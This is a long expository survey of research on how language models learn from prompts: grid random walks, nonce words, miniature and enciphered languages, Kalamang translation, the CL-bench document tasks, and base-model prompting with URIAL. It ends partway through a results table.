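Very few documents contain words listed in the order of a random walk, followed by questions about positions on an unmentioned grid. A language model has therefore had almost no training on this task, and it might fail simply because it doesn't link the examples to the walk.

Lepori and colleagues anticipated this and tried a prompt with three rounds, each containing a 500-step walk on the same 25-word grid and three examples of the same rule. This gave the model several chances to notice the connection, but the open models still did poorly. They also told the reasoning models the size of the grid and that the examples mapped words at one position to words at another. Accuracy improved but was still not perfect. Since these hints removed most of the doubt about what the task was, at least some of the remaining errors must come from putting words in the wrong places.

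Limited reasoning is another possible cause. Lepori and colleagues capped the Gemini models at 5,000 tokens of reasoning to avoid timeouts, and copying out the walk would use almost a third of those tokens. They report that the cap made little difference in early trials. GPT-5 determined its own reasoning length and also failed on grids.

### Demonstrations from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues found a prompt that helps much more than three rounds on one grid. They put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, examples and correct answer. Every demonstration arranged the words differently, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to the next. They tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, including three base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on five kinds of grid. The walks were only 48 to 80 words long. Accuracy rose for every model,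 and it also rose when the demonstrations came from grids of a different shape.

Much of this improvement came from elimination. In every demonstration on the 16-word grid, the right answer is a word that none of the examples has used, so a model can learn to rule out the words already used without using the grid's structure. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question, which destroys the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before.

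Results from three newer commercial models are better evidence that the walk itself mattered. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning switched off or set to low, and allowed them only 16 tokens to answer. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered the three models' scores. On the 16-word grid, when elimination left three possible words, the models also chose correctly much more often than the 33% expected from guessing, and they did so more often as demonstrations were added.

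Lepori and colleagues' results on grids therefore apply to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and open models of the same generation, tested without full demonstrations on other grids. Matsutani and colleagues did not run the newer models with long reasoning, so their scores don't show how those models would do on the original test if allowed to draw the grid themselves.

### Whether demonstrations make the map matter

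In the open models, demonstrations did not improve the map. Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from two words' representations whether the words were neighbours. In the middle layers of the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe scored a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of non-neighbours about 78% of the time without demonstrations and 76% with 16, where guessing would give 50%. But as demonstrations were added, the representations of the words in the examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map fading, reflected the grid more closely. The model also attended relatively more to the walk when it answered. One would expect these changes if demonstrations taught the model to use the map.

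Matsutani and colleagues then tested the map's causal role, which Lepori and colleagues had not done. They repeatedly removed the directions from which the probe could read the grid, and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. Write $G$ for the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when they removed the map, and $R$ for the drop when they removed random directions, with the number of demonstrations as a subscript. For the smallest Qwen3 model on the 16-word grid, the change was

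$$(G_{16} - R_{16}) - (G_0 - R_0) = (0.106 - 0.052) - (0.117 - 0.221) = 0.158 .$$

Without demonstrations, removing the map did less harm than removing random directions, which supports the claim that the map was inert. With 16 demonstrations, removing the map did more harm than removing random directions. The difference went in the same direction for all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five grids, and was statistically significant for 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on its map, though only in part.

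The results support a weaker conclusion. In the example, removing the map did slightly less harm with demonstrations (0.106) than without them (0.117). The gap between this harm and that of random removal grew because random removal became much less harmful. That happened in all 15 combinations, while the harm from removing the map rose in only eight, including all five for the largest of the three models. Demonstrations may have made the models less sensitive to disturbances in general, in which case the larger gap doesn't mean they used the map more. The removal was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a newly trained probe could still tell neighbours from other words about 70% of the time, so these figures may understate how much the map mattered.

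Matsutani and colleagues report that demonstrations help with other tasks besides grids of fruit. With demonstrations, models get better at choosing the next action on unfamiliar websites and finding legal moves in the board game Othello. They also do better on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The puzzle result is hard to interpret because fully correct answers were so rare that the researchers counted correct cells instead. A model that just copied the input would get 51% of the cells right on the first version of the puzzles and 57% on the second.

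*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports a clearer link between structure and use, in a task with invented words. The correct responses depended on a hidden context that changed occasionally. After a change, a model that had received feedback on one word could in principle infer the new responses to all the others. In sessions where models made this inference, their representations separated the hidden context from the identity of the word, and the context shifted the representations of different words in a similar direction. This arrangement was weaker in sessions without the inference. This is a correlation, but it suggests that whether a model can use a structure may depend less on whether a researcher can decode it than on whether the model represents it in the same way for words it has not yet seen in the new context.

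## Learning invented words and unfamiliar languages from the prompt

People usually learn a new word from sentences that use it. Someone who reads only "I gave the wug some milk" can tell that "wug" is a noun, that its plural is probably "wugs" and that a wug can drink. The psychologist Jean Berko used the word in 1958 to study how children learn word endings. Researchers now give language models nonce (made-up) words like it, because a model's weights should contain no facts about what a wug is.

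### What a connecting word implies

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested inferences that depend on a connecting word. "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. So does "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", but the reader has to work out which preference the speaker's dislike would predict, and then reverse it.

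Seventeen open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights were tested on 8,880 such questions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. With causal words such as "because" and "so", 13 of the 17 models beat guessing by at least five percentage points. With "although", "even though" and similar words, all 17 scored about 50%. Neither larger models nor instruction-tuned ones were reliably better. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on another model's written reasoning beat the ordinary versions on everything except "although" and similar words. It also wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the other models had to answer at once, so the extra steps may explain part of its lead.

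High scores on some of the other questions mean little. If a sentence says that Wugfest took place before Daxday, a model can name the earlier event by picking whichever is mentioned first. This shortcut gives the right answer to 92.5% of the questions with "before", "then" and similar words, but only 56.4% of those with "after", "once" and similar words.

As a control, Brubaker and colleagues replaced the nonce words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose, especially for the larger models, which could now answer from their knowledge of mangos without relying on the sentence. Scores rose least for sentences with "although". Knowledge of the real words supported the right answer in those sentences too, so "although" seems to have pushed the models toward the wrong one. None of these models was among the largest of its time, so the result would need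 to be tested again before it could be applied to current systems.

### Miniature languages

The wug sentences are ordinary English except for the invented word. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, miniature languages with their own rules, taken from three experiments that psychologists had run on people.

In one language with nine invented nouns, some nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to form the plurals of six new nouns. When five of the nine nouns took "-ka", adults in the original study used it for 65% of the new nouns, o3-mini for 76% and gpt-4o for 42%. When only three took it, adults used it for 52%, o3-mini for 57% and gpt-4o for 5%. Those three nouns were the most common, so 59% of the plurals in the examples still ended in "-ka". gpt-4o's use of "-ka" apparently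 depended more on how many different nouns took the ending than on how often it occurred. This resembles the behavior of children in the original study, whose use of "-ka" fell from 92% to 17%.

In another language, certain marker words could appear only before certain other words. After reading 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 more without feedback. Neither model accepted any incorrect sentences, but gpt-4o accepted only about 60% of the correct ones and o3-mini accepted hardly any. In many runs, o3-mini wrote afterwards that a sentence had to match one of the examples to be correct. It could also use the examples to repair almost all the incorrect sentences. Its low score therefore depends at least partly on how it interpreted "correct".

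The last experiment used strings of letters with rules about which letter could follow which, and the models were told after each judgement whether it was right. Both models improved with practice, as people do, and did better on the simpler of two sets of rules. Ma and Xu conclude that models resemble people in some areas of language more than in others. The feedback offers another explanation for the improvement, since it told the models what counted as correct. In the plural and letter-string experiments, the 15 runs per condition also provide less evidence than 15 independent runs would, because they were five repetitions of three versions of the material, and the settings for gpt-4o made its answers nearly the same each time.

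### Practice at learning words

Lake and Baroni's network learned nonsense words well because it was trained only on such problems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to English in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*. They collected sentences that shared an uncommon word, such as "ski", and replaced that word with a placeholder token. A model read five of these sentences in a row and learned to predict each from the ones before. They used the same placeholder for every word, so the model couldn't store any one word's meaning in the placeholder's embedding.

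They trained a small model from scratch in this way on 5.8 million tokens of speech addressed to children. After reading four sentences with each of four new words, the model had to choose which word belonged in another sentence. It was right 72% of the time, about the same as Llama-3 8B (71%), which had trained on far more text. A model evidently doesn't need web-scale data to do this if it is trained to. However, sentences that share a word often share a topic, so the model could have matched topics without learning much about the word.

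Wang and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on Llama-3 8B. The model read one sentence that used a new word as, say, a noun and another that used a different new word as a verb, then had to choose which word fit an unrelated sentence. It chose correctly 64% of the time, and 83% after training with the placeholder. Guessing would give 50%.

During this practice, Wang and colleagues froze all the model's weights except the embeddings of two tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. Each token has an input and an output embedding of 4,096 numbers, so training adjusted 16,384 numbers in a model with eight billion. The rest of what the model needed to sort new words into nouns and verbs must already have been in its weights, so the first test understated its ability. Part of the improvement may even have come from removing "dax", the nonce word in the untuned model's prompts,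 because its spelling could have suggested a meaning.

Learning a concept that no existing word expresses is a stricter test. Most of the hidden words were real, and Llama's training data almost certainly covered them. For example, the tuned model inferred from sentences about ancient peoples in what is now Turkey that the hidden word, "Hittites", named such a people. One dataset instead contained blends of two concepts, such as a cello and a bagpipe. GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred new sentences from the tuned version of the base model to those from the original by 55% to 42%. For the instruction-tuned model, it preferred the original's sentences by 52% to 36%. The evidence that practice helps with new concepts is therefore mixed.

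### A language from one grammar book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test that uses a whole language instead of a single new word. In Machine Translation from One Book, a model must translate 100 sentences between English and Kalamang, a Papuan language with very little written material. The model can use a grammar book by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and about 375 other sentences with their translations.

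The score is chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Let $P$ be the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. Then

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

The usual choice of $\beta = 2$ gives more weight to $R$, so omissions lower the score more than additions do. A full calculation averages over sequences of up to six characters, but the example below uses only pairs. If the reference is "bathe" and the translation is "bath", all three pairs in the translation (ba, at, th) occur in the reference, which has four. So $P = 1$, $R = 0.75$ and the score is about 0.79. "Wash" would score zero here despite its similar meaning. But over a whole sentence, even a wrong translation scores above zero, because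 any two texts in the same alphabet share some sequences.

A grammar book contains translated examples as well as rules, which makes a good score hard to interpret. Seth Aycock and colleagues extracted the examples from the Kalamang book and wrote a version without them, so that they could test the two separately. They concluded that the explanations had no significant advantage over the examples. Renhao Pei and colleagues similarly found that for Manchu, a dictionary helped but grammar made no noticeable difference. If this is right, models mostly match new sentences with translated sentences they have already seen. A model would need to use the grammar to form a word correctly when no example shows the form.

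### French and Latin in cipher

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, object that a grammar book stripped of its examples may simply confuse a model, and that nobody knows what a model learned about a real language in training. To avoid both problems, they made new languages by enciphering French and Latin.

The cipher replaces some letters with single letters and others with a consonant and a vowel, and the key changes with every test item. If a key turns "s" into "lo", every French plural in "-s" becomes a plural in "-lo". The words become unrecognisable, but the grammar stays regular. For half the French items, the whole sentence is also reversed letter by letter, which turns endings into prefixes.

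OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini always received the dictionary entries it needed. In one condition, it also received excerpts from a matching grammar book, with rules and translated examples. In another, the excerpts included only the examples, so comparing the two shows what the rules contributed. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference almost exactly.

The rules helped a lot with the simplest task, translating plural nouns from English. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it was right 66% of the time with the excerpts, 15% with the examples alone and never with just the dictionary. Accuracy fell sharply as translations required more rules, to 31% for plural nouns with masculine adjectives and 3% for those with feminine adjectives. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine, so the model had to make them feminine before it could make them plural. Across all 14 constructions,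 average accuracy was 9.5% with the excerpts and 1.8% with the examples alone.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from a stated rule, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Aycock and colleagues. The prompts in the cipher test contained exactly the relevant rules and dictionary entries, which Marmonier and colleagues admit is unrealistic outside an experiment. In the Kalamang book, the relevant rule is one passage among hundreds of pages. Models could apply a rule they are given and still get little from a whole grammar book.

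Marmonier and colleagues then tuned the model on about 5,000 examples based on enciphered French, most of them with worked reasoning. On the French constructions, average accuracy rose from 13% to 88% when the model translated from English with the excerpts and written reasoning. Every test item had a new key, so the model couldn't have memorised the words. But on enciphered Latin, which the tuning data left out, accuracy stayed below 1% for translation from English and fell from about 10% to about 1% for translation into English. Tuning had taught the model to apply French-like rules to new words, but not to apply whatever rules a grammar book contains.

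### Rewarding good translations

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this more general skill. They tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion weights, on seven languages described in published grammars and on four varieties of Romansh, a Romance language spoken in Switzerland. For each sentence, a program retrieved dictionary entries, a few similar sentences with translations and, where available, two grammar passages, and added them to the prompt.

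They compared two ways of tuning on the same prompts. Supervised tuning raised the probability of the reference translation, word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several translations of each sentence, and each received its chrF score as a reward. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

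where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that sentence. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training discourages the first ($A \approx -1.4$), encourages the last ($A \approx 1.4$) and is neutral about the other two.

The test languages not seen in tuning were Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The table gives average chrF scores. For the unseen languages, the averages without context were calculated from the results for each language.

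| Version of Qwen3-4B-Base | Romansh, full context | Romansh, no context | Five unseen languages, full context | Five unseen languages, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Supervised tuning worked better on the Romansh varieties used in training, while reinforcement learning worked better on the unseen languages. Šnajdr and colleagues attribute this to what each method rewards. Supervised tuning supplies the right word, so the model can store pairs of Romansh and German words in its weights. It can then translate Romansh fairly well without a dictionary, but those pairs don't help with Wolof. Reinforcement learning supplies only a score for the whole sentence, which doesn't identify the words the model should have used. The most reliable way to raise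 that score is to look words up in the prompt, which works for any language with a dictionary. Results without the context support this explanation, since removing it hurt the reinforcement-learning model more than the supervised model on Romansh and eliminated its advantage on the unseen languages.

Other differences between the methods may also have contributed. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the model could still write under reinforcement learning, but the supervised model was trained on translations alone and presumably learned to skip the reasoning. The Romansh tests were translations into German and the unseen-language tests were translations from English, so the two sets of scores also differ in whether the model had to understand the tested language or write in it.

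The supervised model's results on the unseen languages are odd too. It beat the untuned model on Kalamang, by 0.29 to 0.26, but scored 0.01 on Kachin, where the untuned model scored 0.12 even without context. A score that low suggests that the supervised model's output had somehow broken down, beyond just failing to use the dictionary. The advantage of reinforcement learning over the untuned model is easier to trust because it held for all five languages and for a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

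To see which materials mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with one kind left out of both training and test. For translation from English into Kalamang, removing the dictionary lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.26, removing the translated sentences lowered it to 0.27, and removing the grammar passages lowered it only to 0.33. This agrees with Aycock and colleagues, but the program had chosen the grammar passages by how many characters they shared, in order, with the text used in the search. A passage that explains a plural ending may look nothing like the sentence that requires it, so the model may rarely have received the rule it needed.

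### How unfamiliar an unseen language is

"Unseen" in that study means absent from the tuning data. Guarani and Wolof each have millions of speakers, and the base model's training data probably included some of both. Even a language with no presence on the web is out of distribution mainly in its words and its combination of rules. Most of its kinds of rule, and most of the things its speakers talk about, will also appear in other languages. Marmonier and colleagues add that such languages often resemble well-documented ones, because they share an ancestor or their speakers have been in contact.

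Models translate constructed languages much better when the vocabulary is familiar. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains texts in 21 of these languages. Interlingua takes its words from natural languages, so many readers will understand "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" (all human beings are born free) without having studied it. In Kotava, which has an invented vocabulary, the same sentence begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf". When ten open models translated the languages into English, they averaged 35 out of 100 for those with borrowed vocabularies and 15 for those with invented ones, on a variant of chrF that also counts whole words.

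Jeong and colleagues ran two experiments, only the first of which tested in-context learning. In that one, they put dictionary entries in the prompt. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores for translation into English by an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones, which the model could already partly read. In the second, they changed the model's weights by training it on translated sentences. After about a million tokens of training, its score for translating English into Klingon had risen from 7.9 to 56.5. This much larger gain shows that the model can learn Klingon from enough training text, but not how much it could learn from a prompt.

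A language's script can also be unfamiliar. Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, looked for languages in which models assign much lower probabilities to a text than to its English translation. They chose 20, including Santali, which has its own alphabet. One of the three models they tested, from DeepSeek, splits Santali almost entirely into single bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it has hardly any tokens for Santali letters or words.

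Li and colleagues asked models to sort sentences into seven topics. To each prompt they added one similar sentence in the same language, with its English translation but not its topic. For languages in which a model had been right less than 30% of the time, this raised accuracy by more than 22 percentage points on average. They present such gains as evidence that models can learn these languages from the prompt. A simpler explanation is that similar sentences tend to be about the same topic, and a model can find the topic in the English translation without learning any of the language. Adding a randomly chosen sentence with its translation, which would teach a model just as much about the language, often made the results worse.

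## Learning invented rules and facts from long documents

Besides grammar books, people give models product manuals, contracts and company procedures, which mix new facts with instructions about how to act on them. CL-bench, a benchmark built by Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University, tests how well models learn from 500 unfamiliar documents of this kind.

An input, including the instructions and the task, averages about 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. Some documents explain specialised knowledge, such as how an invented financial product works. Others give the rules of a game or a programming language, or a procedure to carry out. The rest contain experimental data, observations or simulated environments, and the model often has to find the pattern itself. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks and spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks. About half the tasks come in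 sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

### A request to a drone system

One document is the manual for an invented delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. It lists the functions that control a drone's navigation, cargo and safety. The model has to turn an operator's requests into a program that uses only these functions. It also has to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative.

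In one task, an operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and insists on using force_launch_override() to skip the safety checks. The manual has no such function. To answer well, the model must refuse the command and write a program for a legal flight that calls Safety_request_airspace() with the drone and destination filled in.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the function didn't exist and refused to use it. Its explanation mentioned an error code from the manual, but its alternative program never requested airspace and left out the drone's number and the sector. The response met two of the task's four criteria and therefore failed.

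A model would need the manual to learn the name of the airspace function, but it could have known from its training that aircraft need clearance and that a program needs to be told which drone to fly. Dou and colleagues accept this, saying that the knowledge in CL-bench is new while the reasoning needed to use it comes from the model. A solved task is therefore good evidence that a model can learn new content, but usually content of a familiar kind.

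### The first scores

Dou and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 with reasoning switched on. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%, while its successor GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. Without the documents, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks. Later models may score higher. The research organisation Epoch AI charts scores from CL-bench's public leaderboard.

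Scores depended heavily on how the model had to use the material. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying legal and regulatory provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematics. Legal subject matter alone doesn't explain the high scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on giving legal advice, which required weighing the evidence in a case, than on applying provisions it could look up.

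The lowest average, 11.8%, was for data and simulations. Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at discovering a law than at applying one they have been given. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall score. The observations and simulations lowered the average, and acting in a simulated environment is a different skill from inferring a law. The inputs in this group were also longer than average, and all the models did worse with longer documents. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with documents under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with documents of 32,000 tokens or more.

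One task from this group shows how little induction a failure may involve. The document gives the position of an electron at successive moments as it spirals through a magnetic field, and the user asks at what angle it entered. If the field points along the z axis, the angle depends on how far the electron moves sideways compared with how far it moves forward. The first two rows of data give

$$\tan\theta \approx \frac{6.49\times 10^{-5}}{1.275\times 10^{-4}} \approx 0.509, \qquad \theta \approx 27.0^\circ .$$

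GPT-5.2 got the angle right but failed because it did not justify its assumption about the direction of the field or state the units of the positions. The physics is standard textbook material, so the model needed the document only for the numbers and the instructions on how to answer.

### All or nothing

GPT-5.2 failed the electron task because CL-bench gives no partial credit. Each task has an average of 16.6 criteria, written as yes-or-no questions, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model meets each criterion with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves a task with $n$ criteria with probability $p^n$. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% would then correspond to

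$$0.917^{16.6} \approx 0.237 .$$

On this assumption, a model that meets nearly 92% of the criteria will still fail three-quarters of the tasks.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, run at medium reasoning effort, met 76.01% of the criteria and solved 22.55% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent and every task had 16.6 of them, a model that met 76% of the criteria would solve only about 1% of the tasks.

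The uneven length of the lists could explain part of the difference. If one task has three criteria and another has 30, the average is 16.5. At 76% per criterion, a model would solve the first task 44% of the time and the second almost never, for an average of 22%. Failures probably also cluster, because one misreading can spoil several parts of an answer. The solving rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much of a typical answer was right.

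Marking errors also matter more under this scoring. GPT-5.1 marked all the answers, and Dou and colleagues report that its markings matched those of two other models more than 90% of the time. People who checked 100 of its markings found more than 90% of them accurate. But if a marker wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a typical task would fail about 15% of the time. There is no human score, so it is unclear how often an expert with the same document would meet every criterion.

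The test without documents has a similar limitation. The 0.9% shows that models need the document to give a complete answer, but they might still meet many of the criteria without it. For example, a model that had never seen the SkyNet manual would quite possibly refuse to skip a safety check. Measuring how much GPT-5.1 learned from the documents would require comparing the 76% of criteria it meets with them to the share it meets without them, but Dou and colleagues report only the share of tasks solved without them.

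### What the failed answers left out

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the document, 61.5% misused something in it and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction; many made more than one of these errors. Some weaker models ignored something in the document in about 66% of their failed answers. Misuse was about equally common in all ten models, at 60% to 66%, so the stronger models were somewhat less likely to ignore the document's contents but no better at applying them. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort.

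Zhong and colleagues instead divide the criteria into those that test content, meaning what the answer states, and those that test specifications, which are rules in the document about the form of a valid answer, the steps it must follow or the action it must take. In their example, a user gives the model a long document about an event log and asks it to record any anomalies. If a reserved event number is missing, the document requires the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that reports the gap without the flag gets the content right but breaks the specification.

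They classified 55.4% of the criteria as specifications, 22.6% as content, and the rest as ambiguous. They could trace 95.5% of the specification criteria to the task or the document, usually to an explicit statement. Only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's question alone. Models therefore seldom fail because of requirements known only to the marker. *ContextGuard* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a model follows the main line of reasoning but misses a few requirements scattered through the text. However, it is easier to find the passage behind a criterion after reading the criterion than to predict which passages will matter.

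Zhong and colleagues also describe most failures as near misses, which goes beyond their evidence. They found 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by exactly one criterion, but it failed about 1,470 tasks in all, so these make up only 19% of its failures. It met an average of 71.87% of the criteria per task. Since it met all of them on the 22.55% of tasks it solved, its average on the failed tasks was

$$\frac{71.87 - 22.55}{100 - 22.55} \approx 64\% .$$

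A typical failed answer therefore missed about a third of what the task required.

Specifications don't seem to have been especially hard either. Zhong and colleagues give pass rates for eight types of specification, and their average, weighted by how common each type is, is about 77%, slightly higher than the 76% for all criteria. Specifications account for much of the failure largely because most of the criteria are specifications. Tasks failed by a single criterion are a partial exception, because 75.3% of the criteria missed there were specifications.

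The largest type of specification, at 42.9%, concerns checks and unusual cases, such as the missing event number. Flagging that number is part of how the invented log works, so a model that leaves out the flag has failed to apply one of the rules it was supposed to learn. A single answer can't show whether the model never learned the rule or learned it and then overlooked it. Breaking a specification about exact wording or tone can reasonably be treated as a failure to comply rather than a failure to learn, but these make up only about 4% of the specifications.

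### Writing the requirements down first

Zhong and colleagues tested this by having the model list the requirements before answering. The model then wrote a draft, marked each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and repaired the draft. It was not given the official criteria for the task. GPT-5.1's solving rate rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, from 14.14% to 19.42%.

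The list itself seems to matter, not just the extra computation. A list made for a different task lowered the score below the original, and a general round of criticism with the same amount of computation did not improve it. None of twelve other methods, including better retrieval of relevant passages and several kinds of self-correction, raised GPT-5.1's score by as much as one point.

Neither the weights nor the document changed, so some of the original failures must have happened because the model didn't use information it could extract. The lists covered 94.4% of the specification criteria, although this measure doesn't penalise needless items. Yet the repaired answers met only about 82% of the criteria, by the same weighted average as before. So more than a tenth of the requirements were on the list and still not met, even after the model had checked its own work.

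In *From Context to Skills* (2026), models extracted reusable "skills" from each document by repeatedly setting themselves tasks and attempting them. This raised their scores. Simpler methods that extracted the skills in a single pass brought small gains and sometimes lowered scores, in one case by 2.5 points for GPT-4.1 on rule systems. The paper also reports an unaided score of 21.1% for GPT-5.1, compared with 22.55% and 23.7% in the other two studies, so a gain of one or two points between papers is little evidence of improvement.

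Training, which changes the weights, can also help. *Context-CoT* (2026) reports gains of about four points for two models tuned on worked reasoning about documents, though the models still solved only 12.85% and 7.57% of the tasks.

### Low scores on ordinary material

If new rules were the main difficulty, models should do better on documents that neither conflict with nor go far beyond what they know about the world. *CL-bench Life* (2026), the Tencent and Fudan groups' second benchmark, gives some evidence on this, with 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs. In one task, the members of a book club plan a November dinner over a long chat, and the model has to work out the final date and place, who will come and whether the plan meets everyone's wishes. This task requires the model to learn many particular facts but no unfamiliar system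 of rules.

The ten models in that test solved 13.8% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. These scores are no higher than those on CL-bench, even though the tasks have fewer criteria on average (13.2). The comparison is loose, because the models differ and a messy chat is harder to follow than a well-organised manual. In the group chats, models often confused who was who. Still, the comparison suggests that CL-bench scores are low in good part because the tasks require complete answers about complicated documents, so the scores can't be used to measure how badly models handle novelty.

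In *CLBench-V*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) try to separate these difficulties in documents that contain images, tables and charts. One level of their benchmark tests whether a model can find and read the evidence. Another tests whether it can apply new facts with skills it already has, such as calculating a company's return on equity from its accounts. The highest level requires new rules or conclusions, for example inferring what a recent medical paper found. The best of six models scored 0.2847 out of 1 overall. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B led on finding evidence and on new knowledge, while Qwen3.5-Plus led on applying new facts, so a single average hides differences between models. But because the levels build on one another, a wrong answer at the highest level may still come from misreading a chart.

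### Familiar rules with a change

Inventing a rule ensures that the model hasn't memorised the answers. Altering a familiar rule also tests whether the model will follow the new rule when it has already learned an answer that is now wrong. For example, 15 + 14 is 29 in base ten but 30 in base nine, because 5 + 4 makes one nine to carry and leaves no units.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023 with *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed one assumption in each of several familiar tasks, such as the number base in arithmetic or the starting positions of pieces in chess. GPT-4 and other models of the time could do some of the altered tasks but did consistently worse on them than on the originals. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful.

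A model can state an altered rule correctly and still fail to follow it through a long calculation, because both training and context affect the probability of each token. Suppose, for illustration, that training alone makes the familiar token 1,000 times as likely as the one the altered rule requires, and that reading the rule multiplies the odds of the correct token by 5,000. The correct token is then five times as likely as the familiar one. A model that samples between the two will choose correctly 83% of the time, but it will get ten such steps in a row right only 16% of the time. A model that always takes the likelier token would get all ten right, but it would get all ten wrong if reading the rule multiplied the odds by only 500. Park and colleagues saw a similar competition between training and context when they shuffled the days of the week.

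A lower score on the altered version does not prove that habit caused the errors, because base nine is also less practised than base ten, and most people would be slower at it too. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. A model that answers 29 probably used ordinary addition, while one that answers 31 probably tried to use base nine and made a mistake. A rule of similar difficulty with no familiar counterpart would be a further comparison, because a model could make mistakes with it but would have no old answer to revert to.

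CL-bench contains altered material as well as invented material, including changed historical events and changed scientific and mathematical definitions. Dou and colleagues warn that what a model learned in training may mislead it on the altered material. They report scores by subject and type of task, but not by whether the experts invented or altered the content, so the results don't show how much earlier training lowers scores. *Inverse IFEval*, a 2025 benchmark by Qinyan Zhang and colleagues, tests whether models can drop behavioural conventions they learned in training when an instruction calls for it. Such conventions can come from post-training as well as pretraining, so a base model might follow an unusual instruction that its post-trained version fails to follow.

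## One base model, with and without a prompt

Base models often fail at ordinary requests, and it can be hard to tell whether they lack the ability or the prompt didn't elicit it. One way to find out is to keep the weights fixed, ask the same questions and change only the surrounding text.

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion weights, on 800 ordinary requests and 200 that invited harmful answers. They used four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a template that marked where the request ended and the answer should begin. The second added a few plainly written examples, and the third instead added examples that a program had retrieved because they resembled the request. The fourth, which they called URIAL, used standing instructions and polished examples. GPT-4 graded answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded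 answers to the other requests for safety.

| Prompt for Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average of all six grades | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 3.72 | 157 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
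| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.09 | 4.97 | 4.37 | 179 |

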